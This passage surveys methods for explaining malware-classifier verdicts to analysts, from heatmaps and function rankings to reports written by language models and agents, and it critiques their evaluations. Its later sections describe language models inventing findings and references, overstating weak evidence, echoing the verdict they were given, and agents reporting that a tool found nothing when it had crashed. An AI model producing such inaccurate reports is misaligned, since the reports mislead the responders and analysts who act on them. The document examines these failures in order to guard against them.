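Some researchers turn a program into a picture, with each byte as a grey pixel and the bytes laid out row by row, and train an image network on the result. An explanation of such a network is a heatmap, which colours the regions that contributed most. Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *Through the Static*, rebuilt six of these networks and computed heatmaps with two methods, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Both use the network's last convolutional layer, which consists of several small grids $A^f$ of activations, and the gradient of the class score $s$ with respect to each cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each grid before multiplying, while HiResCAM multiplies cell by cell:

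$$\text{HiResCAM} = \sum_f \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^f} \odot A^f$$

The averaging blurs the map. Brosolo and colleagues got better results with HiResCAM when they used heatmaps to hide unimportant regions from another classifier, whose accuracy rose from 90.7% to 95.4% on one of their three datasets.

An analyst cannot use such a heatmap as it stands, because a bright patch over grey noise has no obvious meaning, unlike one over a dog's head in a photograph. The maps in this study have only 7 × 7 cells. If a one-megabyte program becomes an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, each cell covers about 146 × 146 pixels, or 21 kilobytes, enough for several thousand machine instructions. Because the image wraps at the end of each row, the bytes in a cell are also not contiguous in the file. They come from 146 separate strips of 146 bytes, which start 1,024 bytes apart.

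To get evidence from the picture, an analyst has to convert the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ to file position $1024r + c$, use the program's header to find the section containing that position, and then disassemble the code or read the data there. If the software shrank the image to fit the network, each pixel stands for several bytes and the position is approximate. If the section is packed, the analyst must unpack the program first.

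Brosolo and colleagues did this by hand for several families. In Expiro, the bright area lay at the end of a packed section, just before a rise in entropy, and contained a run of repeated bytes that could serve as a signature. In Vtflooder, it fell between two sections and gave them only a starting point for further analysis. In Elkern, one area matched the file header and another the resources section, where they found strings that identify a program written in Delphi. These networks distinguish malware families and are given no benign files, so a Delphi string may well help them recognise Elkern, but it would not help an analyst decide whether a file is malicious, because legitimate Delphi programs contain the same strings.

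## Second view: explain the verdict by what the program does

Suppose the analyst accepts that the imports, the entropy and the missing signature pushed up the example file's score. The analyst still doesn't know whether the program steals passwords, encrypts files or installs a printer driver, and each calls for a different response. Supporters of the second view want the alert to describe the program's behaviour and point to the code or logged action that shows it. Analysts already use playbooks, incident reports and ATT&CK, which describe what attackers do rather than file features such as a strange compilation date.

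Before they built DeepReflect, Downing, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) consulted four malware reverse engineers, three from government and one from an antivirus company. They concluded that reverse engineers would be more productive with a tool that located the malicious functions in a program and labelled what each one did. Both needs concern the program rather than the classifier. Four people are a small sample, but finding and naming functions is most of what a reverse engineer does by hand.

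### The gap on one list

*FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how little an analyst can learn from an attribution. A network read Android apps as sequences of opcodes, the part of each instruction that names the operation, such as moving a value or calling a function. It classified one app as malware with 100% confidence, and LIME returned the ten opcodes that contributed most, which were scattered through a sequence of 28,245. An app is malicious because of what sequences of instructions do together. Harmless apps also move values and call functions, so an analyst can't use a list of separate opcodes to check the verdict.

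Lists for Windows programs are easier to read, but they have a related problem. He et al. point out that an attribution cannot restore information that feature extraction discarded. The original EMBER features, for example, hash lists of strings into a fixed number of columns, so several strings can share a column, and a large weight on that column doesn't identify any one of them. In the example file, the entropy was calculated from byte counts, which don't show what the hidden bytes do once the program unpacks them.

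Researchers have tried to close this gap by locating the functions responsible, translating features into behaviours, and running a separate rule-based tool alongside the classifier.

### Locating the functions

DeepReflect learns what ordinary code looks like and highlights the rest. A disassembler first splits the program into basic blocks, short runs of instructions that end in a jump, call or return. Each block becomes 18 numbers: counts of instruction types, counts of Windows function calls in categories such as files, registry and network, and two measures of the block's place in the flow of the program. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, trains on benign programs only. It rebuilds familiar blocks well and unfamiliar ones badly. If $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of block $i$ and $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the rebuilt value, the error is

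$$e_i = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{j=1}^{18} (x_{ij} - \hat{x}_{ij})^2$$

DeepReflect highlights every block whose error exceeds a threshold. It also groups similar highlighted functions from different malware, so an analyst who labels a few with ATT&CK techniques gets suggested labels for the rest of the group.

Downing and colleagues used 23,307 benign programs from the download site CNET and 36,396 malicious ones from VirusTotal. DeepReflect reduced the number of functions an analyst had to examine by 85% on average. In a program with 565 functions, that would leave about 85. This would help a reverse engineer who has an afternoon to spend, but a first-line analyst could not read that many.

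The team tested accuracy on three programs whose malicious functions they could identify from available source code: the botnet program Rbot and the banking malware Pegasus (not the phone spyware of that name) and Carbanak. They report that DeepReflect detected 80% of the malicious components and capa 43%. However, the team chose a threshold for each program at which DeepReflect's detection rate reached 80%, so its accuracy should be judged by how many harmless functions it flags at that threshold.

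*基于二进制重构的恶意函数异常检测方法* (田, 彭 and colleagues, 2024) presents MalMiner, which resembles DeepReflect and also learns from benign functions. Both tools found 80% of malicious functions, but MalMiner's false-positive rate was 15.8 percentage points lower, so DeepReflect must have flagged at least 15.8% of the harmless functions in that test. The reported differences also imply that capa found about 69% of the malicious functions, far more than 43%, and was more accurate overall than DeepReflect (75% against 70%). DeepReflect's advantage over capa seems to depend heavily on the test programs and on who labelled them.

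DeepReflect also treats unfamiliar code as suspicious, even though it may be harmless. Downing and colleagues warn that if the benign training set had no programs that use the network, every network function would stand out. They add that if the set included remote-desktop software, the same behaviour in malware might not stand out.

FINER starts from the classifier that raised the alert. It computes attributions for whole functions instead of single opcodes or blocks, and it combines up to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For each file, the methods that do best on a removal test get the most weight. The test replaces the $k$ highest-ranked functions with code from benign programs and measures how far the malware probability $f$ falls:

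$$\mathrm{MPD}_k = f(x) - f(x'_k)$$

FINER also retrains the classifier so that its decisions are easier to explain. It adds three kinds of altered files to the training data: malware with the top-ranked parts replaced, labelled benign; malware with the other parts replaced, still labelled malicious; and altered copies of false alarms, labelled benign. The first kind is risky because a wrong explanation leaves the malicious code in a file that the classifier then learns to classify as benign. He et al. found no such damage overall, and the accuracy of their Windows classifier rose from 88.8% to 90.4%.

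FINER ranked the functions in the 13 files that make up the three programs from the DeepReflect study, and it separated malicious functions from harmless ones better than DeepReflect in 11 of those files. One part of Pegasus steals login secrets from the memory of the Windows process that handles authentication. The two functions FINER ranked highest there were the ones that decrypt and dump those secrets. An analyst can read these two functions and confirm the behaviour without trusting the classifier.

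The removal test is less encouraging. Across all six methods, replacing the top 25 functions lowered the retrained Windows classifier's malware probability by only 0.21 on average, and lowering it by 0.5 required replacing about 350. A list of 25 functions may well contain the malicious code, but the classifier's score depends on much more than those functions.

He and colleagues also consulted five experienced malware analysts. All considered highlighted functions more useful than highlighted opcodes, and they chose FINER's explanations over DeepReflect's in every case. The analysts also wanted to see how data and control pass between the highlighted functions, which a ranked list does not show.

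Someya, Otsubo and Otsuka (2023), in *FCGAT*, built the ranking into the classifier itself. Their network turns each function into a list of numbers and mixes in information from the functions it calls. It then gives every function an attention weight and adds the functions up in proportion:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{u_j \cdot q}}, \qquad r = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ represents function $i$, $q$ is a query that the network computes, and $r$ represents the whole program. The analyst sees the functions in order of their weights $\alpha_i$. On two collections of malware families, FCGAT reached about 98% on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false positives. The collections contain no benign files, so the weights can help explain why a file looks like one family rather than another, but not why it looks malicious.

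In another experiment, the network sorted 23,369 malicious files into eight categories with 95% accuracy. When Someya and colleagues kept only the top 1% of each program's functions, about six on average, accuracy fell to 69.7%. It was no higher when they kept 40%. Answering "trojan" every time would have been right for 67% of the files (15,674), so the 69.7% result is weak evidence for their view that six functions can characterise malware.

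Individual rankings vary in quality. In one sample of the GandCrab ransomware, the functions that encrypt and decrypt data received 99.99% of the attention. In another sample they still ranked first and second, but with only 3.3% and 0.8%, and the next three functions had almost as much as the second. Among downloaders, the function most often ranked first opens an internet connection, which makes sense, but the next most common displays a message box.

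Other methods work with smaller pieces of code. *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques* (2024) lists control-flow graphs, function call graphs and graphs of calls to system functions among the inputs for neural networks that classify malware. In a control-flow graph, each node is a basic block and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. An explainer for such a network looks for a small part of the graph that receives the same classification as the whole.

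GNNExplainer learns which edges to keep for one graph at a time, while PGExplainer trains a network that can predict the useful edges of any graph. SubgraphX searches many parts of the graph and rates them with Shapley values. *CFGExplainer* (Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues, 2022) scores blocks instead of edges. One network gives each block a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the numbers that represent the block by that score. A second network predicts the malware family from the result. The two networks train together, so blocks that help the prediction get higher scores. The software then removes the lowest-scoring blocks step by step.

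Herath and colleagues compared the four methods on 1,056 programs, divided equally among 11 malware families and a benign class. They kept the top 20% of blocks and had the original classifier try again:

| Explainer | Accuracy with 20% of blocks | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 70.6% | 3.9 |
| PGExplainer | 33.9% | 6.4 |
| SubgraphX | 19.5% | 127.8 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.7% | 42.8 |

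Guessing among 12 equal classes would be right about 8% of the time, so CFGExplainer's 70.6% is much stronger evidence than FCGAT's similar figure. But the largest graph had 7,352 blocks, and a fifth of that is still 1,470, so an analyst would need a further summary. The computation would also have to finish before the alert reached the queue.

### Translating features into behaviours

Drebin's ready-made sentences were an early way of describing features as behaviour, but each covered only one feature. XMal, a later classifier for Android apps, combines several. It uses attention to select the permissions and function calls that contributed most to the verdict, matches them with stored descriptions of what they do, and produces a short text. If the top features were a call that reads the phone's identity number and the permission to use the internet, the text might describe an app that collects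 the number and sends it to a server. That description could be false even if the app has both features, because the app might read the number for one purpose and use the internet for another.

He and colleagues list TagVet among the security applications of explanation methods. It is designed to check whether the tags that people or tools have attached to malware, such as a family or a function, match what the samples do. TagVet trains a neural network to predict these tags from sandbox logs, then traces each prediction back to individual system calls and their arguments. These explanations need little translation, because a system call with its arguments already describes an action.

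In *A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis*, Homola, Anthony and colleagues (2025) translate the features of Windows programs in the original EMBER dataset into the terms of an ontology they built, before any training. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. Theirs maps imported functions to 139 classes of action from a standard malware vocabulary, grouped into 17 broader categories such as networking. A rule learned from this data can refer to actions as well as file properties. One of their examples describes malware as a file that has a high-entropy section, has a section that is both writable and executable, and can write to files.

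The team trained a neural network on 480,000 files described in this way and computed SHAP values for it on separate test files. The three most influential features were whether the file contains debugging information, whether it is a library rather than a stand-alone program, and whether it has a high-entropy section. None of these is an action. Ten of the top twenty features were actions, but they included closing a registry key and unloading a library, which ordinary Windows software does all the time. A better vocabulary gives the features better names, but the classifier can still rely on the features that are least informative about behaviour.

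Concept learning uses the ontology more fully. It searches for a logical description that fits the malicious files and excludes the benign ones, then uses that description as the classifier. The search is slow. On sets of 1,000 files, two algorithms reached F1 scores of 74% and 77% and wrongly flagged 22% and 15% of benign files, respectively. Learning a separate description for each of five malware families and joining them with "or" improved the results, and one algorithm reached an F1 score of 91% with a false-positive rate of 0.24%. That rate is far closer to what a SOC could tolerate, but the five families are a small part of the malware a SOC receives.

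Malware experts told Homola and colleagues that many of the learned explanations were rather simple and less insightful than they had hoped. The team suspects this is because the data is static, since a list of imports shows which functions a program could call but not how it uses them. They expect sandbox data to give richer explanations, but suitable public datasets are scarce.

### Running a rule tool beside the classifier

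A SOC can also leave the classifier unchanged and run capa on every flagged file. For the example file, the alert would show the score of 0.95 with a match for process injection, T1055, and the location of the matching code. This is the easiest of the three approaches to adopt, because it needs no access to the model and no training data, and capa's human-written rules use the same terms as analysts.

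Written rules can also give wrong results. In the DeepReflect study, capa failed to detect a function that records keystrokes, because the malware looked up the names of the Windows functions while running, so the file contained no recognisable calls. In another case, capa reported a request for a file's size in a function whose source code contains no such request, although a neighbouring function's does. Downing and colleagues suspect that the two tools' disassemblers disagreed about where one function ended and the next began. An analyst checking a match may therefore have to read the neighbouring functions too.

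A correct match is not proof of malice either. The legitimate remote-support tool from the first section would also match the rule for T1055.

### One record for each file

Alharbi and Syed's triage framework, proposed in November 2026, combines these pieces. It gives an investigator one record per file, containing the file's calibrated priority and rank in the week's queue, the verdict, the features with the largest attributions, and the ATT&CK or Malware Behavior Catalog entries that match those features. The record also includes a warning if the file, or that week's files as a whole, differ too much from earlier data for the classifier to be reliable. The paper describes a detailed test protocol but reports no results, so nobody yet knows how well the framework works.

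Its new element is a check on whether the attribution agrees with the file's known behaviours. Two people independently decide which features suggest which techniques, and the paper will report how often they agree. For each file, the software collects the techniques suggested by the top features, $\mathcal{T}^{\text{map}}$, and compares them with a reference set, $\mathcal{T}^{\text{ref}}$, which the creators of EMBER2024 obtained with capa and released with the dataset. The consistency score is

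$$C = \frac{2\,\lvert \mathcal{T}^{\text{map}} \cap \mathcal{T}^{\text{ref}} \rvert}{\lvert \mathcal{T}^{\text{map}} \rvert + \lvert \mathcal{T}^{\text{ref}} \rvert}$$

In the example file, the memory-writing imports suggest process injection (T1055) and the high-entropy section suggests obfuscated files (T1027). The missing signature suggests no particular behaviour, so it drops out. Suppose the reference set contains process injection, starting automatically when the user logs in (T1547) and communicating through a common network protocol (T1071). The two sets share only T1055:

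$$C = \frac{2 \times 1}{2 + 3} = 0.4$$

Half of the suggested techniques are in the reference set, and a third of the reference techniques were suggested. The score is the harmonic mean of these two fractions.

The explanation contains no mistake, despite its low score of 0.4. The file is packed, and T1027 lowers the score only because the reference set omits it. If entropy had not been among the top features, the explanation would have been less complete but would have scored higher, at 2 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.5. Alharbi and Syed acknowledge that a low score may come from gaps in the mapping or the reference tags.

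A false alarm can also get a high score. For the remote-support tool, both sets might contain only T1055, which would give a perfect score of 1. Alharbi and Syed plan to test whether the score separates correct from incorrect verdicts among the highest-priority files, but false alarms like this are a reason to doubt that it will.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the people who build the mapping consult capa's rule files, and capa produced the reference set. If the mapping and capa both treat `CreateRemoteThread` as a sign of injection, they will give the same result for any file that imports it, whatever the program does. The planned baseline, a randomly shuffled mapping, would not reveal this problem, because the real mapping's overlap with capa's rules would be enough to beat it.

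Files whose top features suggest no behaviour get no score and are labelled in the record as not interpretable from the available features. That label could be useful because it would flag verdicts an analyst should be wary of, such as one that rests on a compilation date and a header field.

### True of the file, but not the reason for the verdict

The main objection to this view is that a behaviour report can be true but unrelated to the classifier's decision. Suppose the classifier flags the remote-support tool mainly because it has no signature, and capa reports process injection next to the score. A reader will naturally assume that the classifier detected the injection. The analyst then gains confidence in a verdict that the evidence doesn't support, and the maintainer trying to prevent the next false alarm looks for the cause in the wrong place. The objection applies fully to capa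 and DeepReflect, which run independently of the classifier. It applies less to FINER, FCGAT and the graph explainers, which rank code by its role in a classifier's output.

Supporters of this view reply that triage is a decision about the file. If a sandbox log shows the program writing into the browser's process and contacting an unknown server, the responder should isolate the laptop, whatever the classifier relied on. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier's score would not identify which server to block.

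This reply is convincing when the behaviour is enough to show whether the file is malicious. It is weaker when legitimate software behaves the same way, and it fails when the tool finds nothing. If the score is 0.95 and capa's report is empty, either the classifier is wrong or capa missed something. To judge which is more likely, the analyst needs to know what the classifier based its score on. A sensible alert would therefore show the program's behaviour and the basis for the score under separate headings, so that analysts don't mistake a description of the file for the reason it was flagged.

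### When the code is packed or missing

An empty report is common with packed files, because most of these methods can describe only the code they can read:

| Method | Effect of packing |
|---|---|
| DeepReflect | Needs an unpacked file; otherwise it can examine only the code that does the unpacking |
| FINER | Assumes that other tools have already unpacked the file |
| FCGAT | Tends to recognise the packer instead of the malware |
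| Graph explainers | Can rank only the blocks that the disassembler recovered |
| XMal and the EMBER ontology | Still have some features, but miss permissions, calls or imports that the packer hides |
| capa | Matches only visible code, so hidden behaviours are absent from its report |
| TagVet | Can record what the unpacked code does, if the program runs normally in the sandbox |

Unpacking malware before analysis often fails. Downing and colleagues used an automatic unpacker that succeeded on 47,878 of 64,245 malicious files, about 75%, and they left out the rest, so their results describe malware that is easier to unpack. Code obfuscation is a milder disguise, and DeepReflect's output hardly changed when the team rebuilt Rbot with five kinds of it.

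Someya and colleagues also tried to exclude packed files, but some remained. The function that ranked first in the most trojans (1,316 files) came from packed samples. An explanation based on that function identifies a packer, which may be useful to know, but legitimate developers also use packers.

Code can be missing for other reasons. Even with the source code, Downing and colleagues could not find 14% to 30% of the malicious functions in the compiled programs, partly because the disassembler had not recovered them. Some malware downloads its main component only after it starts, so the file in the alert does not contain it. A sandbox can capture that component if the download works, but malware may be designed not to run in one.

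## Third view: have a language model write the explanation

Even when a list of influential features, a ranking of suspicious functions and a sandbox log are all accurate, the analyst may still have to work out how they fit together. Supporters of the third view give that job to a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to write text in response to instructions. The model gathers the evidence and writes a report.

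Using a language model is appealing largely because it can connect scattered evidence. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android app. One part of the app receives each incoming text message, extracts the sender and the content, and puts them in a queue. Later, Android runs the queued job and another part of the app sends the data to a server. No chain of calls within the app links the two parts, so a tool that follows calls stops at the queue. The permissions show only that the app can read messages and use the internet, as many harmless apps can. Finding out that this app forwards its victim's messages requires connecting the two parts, which a language model can do by reading both.

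A written report can also serve readers with different needs. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, Ng and Milani Fard (2026) told their models to start with a one-line verdict and a summary for non-specialists, then give evidence with references to the underlying data, and later recommend actions for technical and non-technical readers. A first-line analyst could stop after the summary, while a responder could go straight to the list of files and addresses. The analyst can also ask the model questions, such as whether the program in the example file starts again after a reboot and which line of the log shows it.

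These systems differ in what the language model reads and whether it influences the verdict. In some, a separate classifier reaches the verdict, and the language model only turns attributions or a sandbox log into prose. In others, the model reads decompiled code, an approximate reconstruction of the program's source from its machine code. In agent systems, the model runs analysis tools, chooses what to examine next and reaches its own verdict.

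### Writing the report after the verdict

*What Malware Actually Does* (Andam, Grant and Kaabouch, 2026) presents HeteroScan, a web tool whose language model does not affect the verdict. The tool runs an uploaded Windows program in a sandbox and turns the log into a graph of processes, files, registry keys (entries in Windows' settings database), network addresses and Windows functions. It then computes 55 numbers from the graph, mostly counts and ratios, such as how many registry keys the processes read. Three tree-based classifiers each use these numbers to estimate the probability that the program is malicious, and HeteroScan compares the average with a threshold to reach a verdict.

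The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only then receives the verdict, the confidence and a summary of the log, including the names of processes, functions, files, registry keys and network addresses. It returns a short description of the behaviour, the three most suspicious indicators, a guess at the malware family and a list of ATT&CK techniques. The model is instructed to use only what the sandbox observed, but the published pipeline has no later step that checks each sentence against the log.

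The team used five consistency checks to evaluate reports on 20 malicious programs, each from a different family. The average score was 4.4 out of 5, and 12 reports passed every check. Three checks test whether the report mentions registry, network or process activity when there was enough of it. A fourth tests whether the report's verdict matches the classifier's, which the model had been given. The fifth fails a report that claims file encryption when the program wrote no files, and it is the only check that can catch an invented finding. The score therefore shows that the reports covered the main kinds of activity, but it is very weak evidence that their statements were true.

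All 20 reports were about malware, so the evaluation did not cover false alarms, although the classifier flagged 16 of the 109 benign files in its test set (15%). In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (2026), Zeltser, who created a widely used malware-analysis toolkit, advises analysts to describe a sample to an AI agent in neutral terms, because the agent may adopt the verdict that their wording implies. HeteroScan gives the model the classifier's verdict outright, so when that verdict is wrong, the model may well write a convincing explanation that supports it.

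The sandbox also limits what the model can describe. Andam and colleagues excluded programs that did too little while running, which left only 1,793 of their 6,835 malicious programs (26%). They excluded all 200 samples of the Phorpiex family because these briefly checked their surroundings and stopped within seconds. The model would have almost no evidence about such files.

### Reading decompiled code

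Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026), in *LCC-LLM*, have the model read the program itself. Their system handles an uploaded Windows file in six steps:

1. It identifies the file type from its first bytes and runs a fixed set of static tools. These produce decompiled C code, assembly code, graphs of the program's structure, header data, a list of suspicious Windows functions and capa matches.
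2. It searches a library of security knowledge, including ATT&CK and descriptions of malware families. One search looks for exact terms, such as a technique number, and another for passages with a similar meaning. The system merges the two rankings and keeps the best passages.
3. It puts the passages and the tool output into the prompt for a specialised agent or for a language model that the team trained further on malware reports. Supplying a model with retrieved text in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation.
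4. It extracts every checkable indicator from the model's answer, such as network addresses, file hashes and technique numbers, and labels each one verified, valid but unverified, or invalid.
5. It scores the whole answer for density of information, completeness, repetition, length and agreement with the evidence. Depending on the weighted total, it accepts the answer, asks for another with feedback, or fills in a template with validated facts.
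6. It attaches the verified indicators and the code evidence to the final report.

This is a tighter link than an instruction in a prompt, but step 4 can check only indicators, such as a server's address. If the report says that the program steals passwords, there may be no indicator to check, and only the score for agreement with the evidence can catch a mistake. The other four scores in step 5 measure the form of the answer, so a well-organised false report could do well on them.

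The published results show that a model's answer can resemble the reference answer and still be wrong. The team converted the trained model's answers and the reference answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity over 43 kinds of task was 0.634. On naming the malware family, the model scored 0.655 but named the right family in 0% of cases, because it kept writing the word "classification" in place of the name. On ATT&CK techniques, the similarity was 0.761, but only 53% of the techniques the model listed were correct, and it found 36% of the techniques in the reference. These scores appear to describe the trained model alone, without the retrieval and validation steps, so the full system may do better.

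The answers were also too slow and too long for a first-line analyst with five minutes for an alert. One about code injection took 514 seconds and ran to 719 words, and its opening paragraph described the writer as "not super experienced with reverse engineering". Several others reached the length limit before they were complete.

### An agent that investigates

Qian and colleagues' system, Malaika, uses one language model (DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main tests) in four roles to analyse Android apps. In one role, the model summarises the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. Meanwhile, ordinary software decompiles the app and looks for functions that call sensitive Android features or contain suspicious text. It ranks these functions by how many of these signs they show, and they become starting points for the analysis.

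An Explorer takes one starting point and forms a hypothesis about what the code does. It can request a summary of a function, a list of its callers, or a summary of the surrounding class, and continues until it has enough evidence. Once it has found a concrete behaviour, it may search ATT&CK for a matching technique. A Reviewer then checks whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the reasoning fits the code and whether the technique matches the behaviour. It either accepts the finding or sends it back. Up to five Explorer-Reviewer pairs work at once. The search stops after five accepted malicious findings, and a Summariser writes the report and the verdict. The Summariser may include only techniques that the Reviewers accepted.

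An analyst can trace each finding back through the review, the retrieved technique and the functions the Explorer read to a starting point in the code. But the Reviewer uses the same model as the Explorer, so both could make the same mistake.

Qian and colleagues tested Malaika on MalEval, a benchmark that several of them had helped create. It contains 230 malicious and 25 benign Android apps with analyst-written reports. Malaika scored 69.4 out of 100 for agreement with the behaviours that analysts had recorded, compared with 61.5 for MalEval's own single-pass method. A language model rated the quality of Malaika's reports at 56.2 and the single-pass method's at 43.9. Malaika misclassified 16% of spyware, 71% of adware and every rootkit (malware that hides deep in the system).

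The team then took 20 apps and compared the ATT&CK techniques in each report with those documented for the app's family. They also tested two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The table gives averages over three runs:

| System | Language model | Techniques in the reference | Techniques not in it | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 | 37 | $0.33 |
| Malaika | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 57 | $1.67 |
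| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 159 | 110 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with malware-analysis instructions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 209 | $0.42 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 56 | 41 | $0.96 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the structure around the model matters as much as the model. The two DeepSeek-V3.2 rows support this, since Malaika's structure cut the unmatched techniques from 209 to 37. With Opus 4.7, Claude Code found more than twice as many documented techniques as Malaika, but only 59% of the techniques it listed were in the reference, against 67% for Malaika. A responder who wants to know everything a program might do could reasonably prefer the longer list. Malaika's structure also worked less well with GPT-5.4, so its benefit depends on the model.

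The reference is also imperfect, because it describes malware families rather than individual apps. In a sample of the GolfSpy spyware, Claude Code reported nine techniques that were not in the reference, and Malaika reported three. Three of Claude Code's nine and one of Malaika's three were real behaviours missing from the family's documentation.

The team removed one part of the system at a time to find out which parts keep the reports accurate. Unmatched techniques rose from 37 to 121 without the static-analysis tools and to 97 without the ATT&CK search. Without the Reviewer, unmatched techniques rose to 40 and matched techniques rose from 75 to 78. Both differences are no larger than the variation between runs, although the Reviewer roughly doubled the cost. The accuracy seems to come much more from giving the model good evidence than from having the same model check its own work.

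Malaika's reports also vary between runs. On average, two runs on the same app shared 61% of the techniques that either run listed, compared with 20% for Codex with GPT-5.4. An analyst who reruns such a system to confirm a surprising finding may get a different list.

### Systems in use

Companies have deployed or tested similar designs. VirusTotal's Code Insight, introduced in 2023, shows a model's summary of a file's code alongside the antivirus results. In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, an agent that analyses Windows files with decompilers and other tools, records the evidence for each finding and reaches its own verdict. Microsoft tried it on nearly 4,000 files that its automated systems could not classify. About 89% of the files that Project Ire called malicious were malicious, but it found only about 26% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign files. These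 were hard cases, and language models have improved since. Still, a 4% false-positive rate would be far too high for the mostly benign files that a SOC scans, so an agent with that error rate suits the small set of files that would otherwise go to a reverse engineer.

Zeltser recommends a similar division of labour for analysts who work with agents. The agent may plan the work, run the tools and interpret their output, but the analyst verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions.

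### Testing the explanations themselves

Does retrieved background knowledge improve a malware report? Ng and Milani Fard tested this with data from 1,702 VirusTotal reports, which list such things as function calls and registry changes. Three models wrote explanations from this data alone and then with passages from a library of 26 documents, including ATT&CK and descriptions of malware families. Two different embedding models, which convert text into numbers for the search, selected the passages. The score measures how close each explanation is in meaning to the one that GPT-5.1 wrote without retrieval:

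| Model | No retrieval | Smaller embedding model | Larger embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.841 | 0.818 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.905 |

Ng and Milani Fard conclude that retrieval often makes explanations worse, because it distracts the model with generic descriptions when the data already contains what it needs. Their results support this only weakly. The scores measure similarity to the text GPT-5.1 writes without retrieval, not correctness. GPT-5.1 therefore scores 1.000 without retrieval, and any change to its text lowers the score, even a correction. DeepSeek-R1's scores fall by less than 0.004, and the researchers treat differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as the smallest that matter. The remaining results are one clear fall and one small gain, both for GPT-OSS.

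Their explanation is still plausible and compatible with Malaika's results. Malaika searches ATT&CK for a behaviour's proper name only after it has found the behaviour, whereas Ng and Milani Fard add background before the model has described anything. Retrieval probably helps more with naming behaviours than with finding them.

A stricter test compares explanations with a known attack. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) introduces AuditBench, a benchmark built from 51 scenarios on Windows and Linux machines. In some scenarios the models had to decide whether an alert was real, and in others they had to find how an attacker kept access to a machine, moved to another one or took data out. The models read operating-system logs, not files, so the results apply to malware reports only indirectly.

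For each attack, a language model combined the researchers' record of it with ATT&CK's description of the technique into a single account. A second model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well this account supported the explanation being tested. The average scores across five models were 3.79 for judging alerts, 4.23 for stolen data, 4.42 for continued access and 4.64 for movement between machines. Two of the researchers also rated 30 explanations, and the second model's ratings were within one point of their agreed rating in 93% of cases.

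These scores cover only explanations of attacks that the models had correctly found, and leave out explanations of false alarms, which were common. An analyst who receives an explanation doesn't know which kind it is, and so doesn't know whether the scores apply to it. In the scenarios drawn from a large public collection of logs, all five models caught every attack in the alert-judging task, but the two Gemini 2.5 models also flagged about 80% of the benign log segments as attacks, Llama 4 Maverick 17%, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini 8%. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms.

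CyberSOCEval, a 2025 benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, uses multiple-choice questions about sandbox reports, so it doesn't need a judge. The scoring is objective, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can write a sound explanation.

### Invented findings

Language models sometimes generate claims that their input does not support. In a malware report, an invented server address could lead a responder to block a legitimate service, and an invented capability could lead to an unnecessary shutdown.

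The rate of unsupported claims can be low when the model has a narrow task. In *AsmRAG*, Karbab (2026) gives the model a function from the suspicious file and a similar one from known malware, and asks what they have in common. An audit of 2,148 claims in the resulting explanations found that 2.6% were unsupported, as were 7.3% of the claims about behaviour. Of the 527 references that the audit could check, 11 were fabricated. Longer reports are more likely to contain an unsupported claim. If each of 20 claims had an independent 2.6% chance of being unsupported, 41% of reports would contain at least one.

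The usual reply is that software can check much of this automatically. It can look up whether a technique number exists and whether an address appears in the log, as LCC-LLM's validation step is designed to do. In the GolfSpy case, such a check would have caught one of Claude Code's errors, a technique number that isn't in ATT&CK's mobile catalogue. It would have missed the more common error of assigning a real technique number to behaviour that didn't match it. For example, Claude Code treated the app's requests for sensitive permissions as an attempt to gain administrator rights.

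Zeltser's checklist covers errors specific to agents. An indicator in the report may come from an analysis tool's help text, not from the sample. An agent may report that a tool found nothing when the tool had crashed or timed out. He advises analysts to have the agent cite the tool output behind each finding and then to confirm that the output is in the log. This works but takes time, so it makes more sense for the two or three claims on which a decision depends than for every sentence of a report.

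### Fluent text and weak evidence

A claim can have some support and still be much stronger than its evidence. HeteroScan's report on a sample of njRAT, a remote-control program, named process injection as the main sign of a threat, based on calls to `NtProtectVirtualMemory` and `LdrLoadDll`. The first function changes the permissions on a region of memory and the second loads a library, and ordinary Windows programs use both all the time. The sample was malware and may have injected code, but these two calls are poor evidence of injection. A confident sentence with a technique number makes them look like proof, though an experienced analyst would pass over them in a list of functions.

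Anand and colleagues found a related pattern in false alarms when they read the explanations for 19 benign events that at least four of the five models had flagged. In 18 cases, the models relied heavily on names, such as a scheduled task called `clear_logs` or a script called `invis.vbs`. In 17 cases, the explanations also cited the order of events. Names are unreliable evidence because administrators and malware authors alike can call a script anything they want.

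One reply is to make the report show how strong its evidence is. Zeltser asks whether the evidence for a claim is a piece of text in the file, code capable of the behaviour, or a record of the sample doing it. For the example file, the import of `CreateRemoteThread` is the weakest evidence, a function that writes code into the browser's process is stronger, and a sandbox record of it happening is stronger still. If a report labelled every claim this way, analysts could quickly see which ones to doubt.

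Comparing several models may also help. Across AuditBench's tasks, 350 false alarms came from only one or two of the five models, so requiring agreement would remove most of them. It would also remove attacks that only one model found.

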